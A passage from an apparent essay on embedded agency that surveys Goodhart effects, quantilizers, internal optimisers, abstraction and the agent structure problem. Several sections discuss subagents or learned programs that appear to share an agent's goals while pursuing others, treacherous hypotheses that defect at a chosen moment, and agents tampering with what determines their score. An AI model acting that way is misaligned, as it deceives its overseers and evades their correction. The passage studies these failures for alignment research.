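Regressional Goodhart is the easiest to work through. Suppose the true values of some options follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, so nearly all lie between −3 and 3. Each option's proxy score is its true value plus or minus 10, with equal probability. One option scores 9.2 and another scores −8.5. The first option's true value is either −0.8 or 19.2, and 19.2 is practically impossible. The second option's true value is either 1.5 or −18.5, so it is almost certainly 1.5. Choosing the option with the higher score is therefore almost certainly a mistake.

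A Bayesian who knows how the noise works makes this correction automatically. But an agent smaller than its world may not have the true kind of noise among its hypotheses, and even if it does, the calculation may be too hard.

For extremal Goodhart, there is a method with a provable guarantee. A quantilizer starts with a distribution over actions that someone trusts, perhaps because it resembles what people normally do. Suppose the proxy's average error under that distribution is at most $c$. The quantilizer ranks the actions by the proxy and picks at random from the top fraction $f$. In the worst case, all the error is in that fraction, so the expected overestimate is at most

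$$\frac{c}{f}$$

If $c$ is 0.1 points, choosing from the top 10% of actions limits the expected overestimate to 1 point. Choosing from the top 1% raises the limit to 10 points, and choosing from the top 0.1% raises it to 100. The formula shows how the limit grows with harder optimisation, but someone still has to supply the trusted distribution and estimate $c$. A quantilizer also has no particular reason to build another quantilizer, so it may not tile.

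An agent can also interfere with whatever determines its score, as in Soares's example of the photograph in front of the camera. Daniel Dewey proposed agents that instead use their current utility function to judge the predicted results of each plan. Tampering with that function doesn't raise a plan's score, so the agent has no reason to try. But if the agent is supposed to satisfy human preferences, it might give people a drug that makes them want only more of the drug.

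Parts of value loading therefore have formal success criteria, if someone supplies the true goal or a bound on the proxy's error. Nobody has a comparable criterion for helping a principal whose goals are inconsistent or depend on false beliefs about the world.

### Optimisers inside the agent

An agent can create the same problem inside itself. Demski and Garrabrant imagine one that wants to save the world, needs money to do it, and sets up a subagent that cares only about making money. The subagent might recommend plans that look profitable but would destroy the world.

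The agent at least knows that it built this subagent, but it can also produce one by accident when it searches a large space of programs for something that works. Some of those programs may themselves search and plan, for goals that merely happened to give good results so far. Such a program has a reason to appear to share the agent's goals while the agent might still reject it.

The Busy Beaver argument shows that no computable rule for how long to test programs before trusting them can guarantee that those that pass will always behave well. Suppose there were a computable rule $f$ such that any $n$-bit program that behaves well for $f(n)$ steps will behave well forever. Any program $q$ could be put inside a larger program that behaves well while it simulates $q$ and misbehaves if $q$ ever halts. Testing the larger program for the required time would then reveal whether $q$ halts. Alan Turing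 proved in 1936 that no general method can do this, so there is no such rule.

The argument is named after a function that Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, which gives the longest time a simple Turing machine with a given number of states can run before halting, starting from a blank tape. For machines with one to four states, the longest times are 1, 6, 21 and 107 steps. For five states it is 47,176,870 steps, and for six it is greater than a tower of fifteen 10s, each the exponent of the one below. The function eventually outgrows every computable function, so a short program can behave well for longer than any computable testing period and then misbehave.

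Finite memory limits how long a program on a real computer can wait, but the limit is too long to help much. A program with a 100-bit counter can wait for $2^{100}$ steps, or about 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second. The argument doesn't rule out proving that a particular program is safe. It also doesn't show that a search is likely to find a program that waits, only that testing can't rule this out.

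Demski and Garrabrant say the main open problem is how to optimise without producing adversarial optimisers. Turning this into a formal criterion would require definitions of "optimiser" and "adversarial" that apply to arbitrary programs. They suggest starting with restricted kinds of optimisation, such as induction. Induction already has a precise score, but a treacherous hypothesis can do well on it.

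Suppose a Bayesian predictor has only two hypotheses left, the true one with a prior weight of 1/1,024 and a treacherous one with a prior weight of 1/64. They make identical predictions for years, so the treacherous one stays 16 times as likely. Then, at a strategically chosen moment, it makes a confident but wrong prediction. The predictor follows it with 94% confidence, loses about 4 bits and discards it for good. The standard guarantee allows this, because 4 bits is well within the 10 bits that the predictor may lose relative to the true hypothesis. A criterion that excluded this behaviour would have to consider how much each mistake harms the agent, as well as how many bits it loses.

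## Whether the parts reduce to one question

A treacherous hypothesis inside a predictor is both a bad model of the world and a part working against the whole, so it belongs to two of the four subproblems at once. Overlaps like this are one reason Demski and Garrabrant deny that the subproblems are separate. We can put their case for unity as an argument with three premises:

1. Alexei, who stands outside his world, has none of the four difficulties.
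2. Emmy has all of them, and she has them because she is part of her world.
3. Nobody can fully solve one of them for Emmy without working on the others.

The first premise is true by stipulation, but the second is more doubtful, because Alexei is also much bigger than his game. A small chess computer has clean inputs and outputs, and nothing on the board can alter its program. But chess has more than $10^{40}$ possible positions, so the computer can't store them all or work out everything that follows from the rules. It has to rely on rough models for much the same reason as Emmy. An agent inside a world must be smaller than that world, but even an agent outside it can be too small to model it exactly. "Separation" therefore covers several assumptions, and we can drop some without dropping the others.

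### Alice's card

The third premise has better support, including a card game that Demski and Garrabrant use to introduce a problem about choice. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability $p$ that the card is high. Alice loses $p^2$ dollars either way. Bob loses $p^2$ dollars if the card is low and $(1-p)^2$ if it is high, so he does best by stating what he believes. They play once, and Bob is good at working out how Alice thinks.

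Suppose Alice draws a low card. If she shows it, Bob says 0 and she loses nothing. If she hides it and Bob says 50%, she loses 25 cents. But if Alice is someone who shows low cards, Bob will conclude that any card she hides is high, and she will lose a dollar whenever she draws a high one.

| Alice's policy | Average loss, low card | Average loss, high card | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always hide | 25¢ | 25¢ | 25¢ |
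| Show every low card | 0¢ | 100¢ | 50¢ |
| Show half the low cards | 22¢ | 44¢ | 33¢ |

No policy does better for Alice than always hiding. If Bob reasons correctly, his probabilities must average 50%. Alice loses the square of his probability, so any spread around that average raises her average loss.

Updateless decision theory gets this right by leaving the choice to Alice's earlier self, who can compare the policies in the table and pick the first. This works because she knows every card she might draw.

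Now suppose Alice draws a joker, which she had never considered. Her earlier self has no policy for it. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an embedded agent must be able to think of new possibilities, so its earlier self doesn't know enough to make all its later decisions. A theory of choice for such an agent therefore needs a theory of how a small agent models a world full of things it hasn't thought of.

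It also needs a theory of trust. The earlier Alice has to let a later Alice, who knows more, handle the joker. But she can't leave every decision to the later Alice, who will want to show a low card once she has one. Garrabrant made this connection in the title of a 2017 post, "Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem".

The problem of trust extends to the agent's own parts. In 2018, Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed making a small agent more capable by simulating it many times in a large tree, where each copy splits its problem into easier pieces. Demski and Garrabrant reply that the agent would have to know how to split problems without creating computations that pursue goals of their own. Such a failure can also damage the agent's model of the world. In their example, one part of an agent forms beliefs and another uses those beliefs to judge its own performance. If the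 second part becomes much more capable than the first, fooling the first may be easier for it than performing well.

### What the dependence proves

A common source doesn't guarantee a single formal statement, because denying an assumption leaves open what should replace it. When mathematicians gave up Euclid's parallel postulate, for example, they got one geometry in which many lines through a point are parallel to a given line and, with some other changes to the axioms, another in which none are. Theories of embedded agents also differ in how they replace the separation of agent and world. Orseau and Ring let the world run the agent's program, while Meulemans and colleagues keep the channels and include the agent's actions in its hypotheses.

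Someone who thinks embedded agency is one problem can answer that the dependence between its parts matters more than their common cause. The equations $x+y=10$ and $x-y=4$ have no unique solution separately, but together they give $x=7$ and $y=3$, so it would be unreasonable to call them unrelated problems. Similarly, we might have to solve choice, modelling and trust together.

This is a good reply to anyone who expects to finish one subproblem before starting the next. It is weaker evidence that the subproblems can be stated as one, because we could write down each equation before solving either, and nobody has written down the equations for Emmy. The subproblems also depend on each other less in idealised cases. Updateless decision theory completely solves the card game if Alice can list the cards, and reflective oracles solve mutual prediction for players with unlimited computing power.

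Demski and Garrabrant end their survey with a summary that also suggests that there are several problems. We lack a good way to model a world larger than ourselves. With such a model, we would still need a way to work out what our actions would lead to. If we had that too, we would have to settle what our goals are, and an agent that had managed all of this might still fail to act reliably on its goals. So solving one part could be necessary for solving the next, but not sufficient.

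### Does it all come down to abstraction?

The most detailed attempt to reduce the four parts to one comes from John Wentworth (2019), in *Embedded Agency via Abstraction*. He claims that the problems of embedded agency mostly reduce to problems of abstraction, which means throwing away information about a system while still predicting some aspects of it reliably. A street map leaves out potholes and water pipes but still gives distances. An engineer treats 0.01 volts and 0.02 volts alike as a logical zero. He offers this as an intuition, without a proof, and applies it to each part:

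- An agent smaller than the world has to discard information, so it needs to know which questions its reduced map can still answer.
- To choose, it must ask the map what would happen if it did something it won't in fact do. The map therefore has to represent causes and effects, and show which parts of the world are the agent's own computations.
- To improve itself, it needs a map of its own map-making, and it has to carry its goals from an old map to a better one.
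- To keep its parts in line, it must recognise other map-makers, including any inside itself. Since the agent consists of ordinary parts, the theory has to be computable and can't rely on oracles.

The hardest case for this approach is a map that changes what it describes. Suppose 1,000 drivers can take either of two roads, and a road with $n$ drivers takes $10+n/100$ minutes. If a traffic app forecasts 10 minutes for an empty road and sends everyone down it, the drive takes 20 minutes. If the app instead picks a road at random for each driver, about 500 take each one, and it can correctly forecast 15 minutes for both. Wentworth hopes that a theory of ordinary maps will show what to aim for in a map like this, so he would develop the ordinary theory first.

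He thinks the need for randomness may also come from throwing away information. Suppose someone rolls a 3 and a 5 and wants to forget the sum but remember as much else as possible. They can choose a pair at random for each of the other ten possible sums, add the real pair for eight, and remember only that the roll was one of these eleven, giving each the probability its sum had before the roll. This uses random choices even though the dice don't respond to anyone's beliefs. A commenter on the post suggested that ordinary uncertainty might be fundamentally different from having to treat something as random because it depends on one's own prediction.

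Wentworth's reduction leaves out part of decision theory. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the agent's map has to specify whether changing the agent's move also changes its twin's. Wentworth regards the treatment of copies as a question for decision theory, to be built later on top of a theory of abstraction. That order of work may be sensible, but abstraction alone doesn't determine which map the agent should use, and Cartesian frames also left that choice open.

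His later work has produced exact results about ordinary maps. With David Lorell, he defined a "natural latent", a summary of several observations that meets two conditions. The observations must be independent once we know the summary, and we must be able to recover the summary without any one of the observations. The bias of a coin is roughly a natural latent of two batches of 10,000 tosses. Once we know the bias, seeing one batch doesn't help us predict the other, and we can estimate the bias to within about a percentage point from either batch alone.

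Suppose $\Lambda$ is an exact natural latent of observations $X_1$ and $X_2$, and another observer uses a different summary, $\Lambda'$, that also makes them independent. Then $\Lambda'$ determines $\Lambda$:

1. We can compute $\Lambda$ from $X_1$ alone, as $f(X_1)$, or from $X_2$ alone, as $g(X_2)$.
2. Given $\Lambda'$, the two observations are independent, so $f(X_1)$ and $g(X_2)$ are too.
3. But they are always equal. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies, so $\Lambda'$ fixes the value of $\Lambda$.

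If both summaries are natural latents, each determines the other, so two observers can end up with the same abstraction even if they describe the world very differently. This could help with Soares's worry about identifying diamond in an unfamiliar physics. But the theorem takes the distribution of the observations as given, so it doesn't cover a world that changes in response to an observer's model of it, which is the case Wentworth hoped the ordinary theory would help explain.

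### One decision or a life

The longest exchange under Wentworth's post was about whether to start with an agent that makes one decision or one that persists over time. Wentworth pictured the universe as a giant circuit and an embedded agent as a box around a finite piece of it. That piece takes in information, computes for a while, and outputs one decision. A commenter proposed thinking of an agent "more as a flow through a fluid". The commenter also regarded robust delegation as central, although Wentworth had called it the hard mode of the problem.

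The commenter's main reason was that an agent under logical uncertainty doesn't know all the consequences of its beliefs, so we can't expect it to get any particular decision right. We can only ask that its decisions improve over time, provided nothing kills it. Logical induction sets this kind of standard, since it can allow bad prices on any given day. The commenter added that updateless decision theory is interesting largely because it keeps an agent consistent over time. Kosoy also tries to unify the subject through learning, by seeking a formal standard for learning agents that would cover all of it.

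Wentworth accepted much of this but thought it was the wrong place to start. He argued that we need a theory of finite agents to know what a theory of learning processes is supposed to produce. A cat is one such agent, since it doesn't live forever or converge on ideal behaviour. People knew that cats pursue goals, and roughly what those goals were, long before anyone understood how cats evolved.

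The commenter answered that Wentworth was overstating the case, since his own account of single-celled organisms resembled a gradual learning method more than a calculation of the best action. AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022) describes how the bacterium *E. coli* finds sugar. It keeps swimming while the sugar concentration rises. When the concentration falls, it stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction. Bacteria in a tray soon gather round a sugar cube this way.

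The example supports each of them in part. A bacterium that measured the sugar only once couldn't tell whether to keep going, so even this very simple agent needs measurements from more than one moment. But the rule is short and finite, and we can understand how it works without knowing how it evolved or assuming that the bacterium gets better at following it. The commenter also conceded that theories of long-run learning tend to avoid finite problems. An agent with one chance to cross a bridge faces a finite problem, so it needs something those theories don't provide.

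They disagree mostly about the order of work, and both expected a full theory to deal with persistence eventually. But Wentworth himself expected to need a further theory of the processes that produce agents, which counts against the claim that solutions will "drop out naturally" once we understand abstraction.

### From good behaviour to structure

Orseau and Ring's definition did not specify how Emmy should think. If an agent had to think in a particular way to do well enough, we could use one criterion of success to learn about its models, choices and goals too. This hope motivates the agent structure problem, the question of whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like structure. Dovetail, a group that works on the question, reports in *Agent structure problem* that Garrabrant wrote a short post about it in 2019 and that Wentworth offered a bounty for progress on his own version.

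Alex Altair's *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024) describes agent structure as having three parts: a model of the world that starts out uninformed and learns, a planner that predicts the results of possible actions, and a representation of values used to choose among those results. Altair imagines running every policy in one class in each environment from another class, discarding the policies that perform badly, and asking what the rest have in common.

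The environments have to vary enough. If they are all mazes without loops, an agent can always find the exit by following the left-hand wall, without a model or plan. The bare heart in the Game of Life similarly did well because it faced only two kinds of world.

Look-up tables are another obstacle. Any successful policy can be replaced by a table that lists what to do after each possible sequence of observations. The table behaves identically but has no agent-like structure. Altair suggests excluding such tables by limiting the length of a policy's description. If each observation is one bit, a table needs more than a million rows for the twentieth step alone, so a short policy that does equally well must have compressed the table somehow. But a limit that is too tight will exclude real agents too.

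Altair wants a function that takes a policy's description length, its running time and how far it falls short of ideal performance, and returns the minimum agent structure the policy must have. He says this is not yet a theorem, or even a conjecture, because he hasn't defined most of the objects in it. The main missing definition is a measure of agent structure.

Defining the behaviour is hard too. Wentworth's version concerns systems that robustly steer distant parts of the world into a small set of states. In the comments on his *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022), someone suggested a virus that steers a whole population towards coughing without planning anything. One possible answer was that a planner must have built the virus, which would save the claim by locating the structure in the virus's cause instead of in the virus.

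A positive answer would make a single formal statement more plausible, and Dovetail argues that it would also support whichever definition of an agent the proof used. A negative answer would mean that very different mechanisms can act well in a wide range of worlds. But Altair keeps a clean boundary between policy and environment because embedded versions seem substantially harder, so even a proof would at first apply only to agents like Alexei, who are separate from their environment.

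### Doubts that agency has a simple theory

All these reductions assume that the parts reduce to something fairly simple. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, doubted this in September 2018. *Something like realism about rationality* records that he introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" then, for the attitude that intelligence is more like momentum than like evolutionary fitness. The momentum of a slow-moving object is its mass times its velocity, whatever the object is. Fitness is just as useful an idea, but no biologist can write a simple equation for it in terms of an organism's traits, because it depends on nearly everything about the organism and its surroundings.

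If agency is like fitness, we should expect useful theories of particular aspects but no short formula for the whole. Ngo later made the objection more specific by arguing that, although one animal can be fitter than another, "perfect fitness" may be meaningless, and so may "perfect rationality". If so, a theory that starts from a perfect agent and then tries to embed it in the world starts from something incoherent.

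Demski replied that his view was closer to the fitness side. Biologists can't write down an organism's fitness, but the theory of evolution is still valuable, and he hoped for a comparable theory of agents. He also said that researchers on embedded agency had inherited the ideal of perfect rationality from Bayesian decision theory and were trying to dismantle it. Logical induction, for instance, defines rationality by how a reasoner improves.

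Kosoy defended a stronger view. She argued that physicists and economists build successful mathematics on fuzzy concepts such as "atom" and "demand", and that a general theory of intelligence doesn't have to describe the details of human brains, just as a general theory of planets doesn't have to predict the coastline of Africa. She compared the theory she wanted to complexity theory, from which programmers rarely get the best algorithm but do learn what kinds of guarantee to expect.

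A similar argument followed *Agent foundations* (Altair, 2025), which likens the field to computer science. Altair says that people need some experience of computing machines to form the right concepts, but can then work out much of the theory of computability without experiments. An anonymous commenter objected that computation may be unusually easy to formalise neatly, and that people who use it as their model are assuming agency will turn out the same way. Another commenter listed successes of reasoning from first principles, including Turing machines and Erwin Schrödinger's prediction that genes consist of an aperiodic crystal. The first commenter replied that the successful theories had survived only because scientists then tested them.

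Ngo wrote in that discussion that he had changed his position "dramatically" and now held something very close to the realism he had criticised. That doesn't refute his original argument. Logical induction and the grain of truth results are better evidence against the strongest form of that argument, because they show that at least some aspects of reasoning have precise and fairly general theories. They don't show that a simple theory covers all of agency, and someone who thinks agency is like fitness could accept both results.

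### A confusion that comes before a problem

Demski and Garrabrant could say that much of this misses their point. They describe their work as closer to science than to engineering, and as starting from curiosity and confusion rather than the requirements of a particular system. They suspect that our basic concepts of agency are wrong. On that view, a formal statement would come late in the research, and demanding one at the start would risk entrenching the wrong concepts.

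The history of computation supports them. In 1928, David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a procedure that would decide whether any given formula of logic is valid. The question was clear enough to work on, but proving that no such procedure exists required a definition of "procedure". Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each supplied a definition in 1936 and used it to give that proof. Embedded agency could likewise be a good subject that doesn't yet have a formal problem statement.

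But a confusion can also turn out to be about two things. Before Joseph Black's work in the 1760s, people often failed to distinguish how hot something is from how much heat it contains, and clearing up that confusion required two quantities. So Demski and Garrabrant could be right that we are confused about agency but wrong to call it a single concept.

One test of whether embedded agency is a single problem is whether different definitions of it agree, as they did for computation. Church's and Turing's definitions looked nothing alike, but Turing proved that they picked out the same functions, which was strong evidence that both men were defining the same thing. The proposals for embedded agents don't agree like this so far. A motionless lump of cells can get the top score under Orseau and Ring's definition. Infra-Bayesian physicalism defines an agent as a program that turns histories into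 actions, so it would be hard to identify any agent in that lump under its definition.
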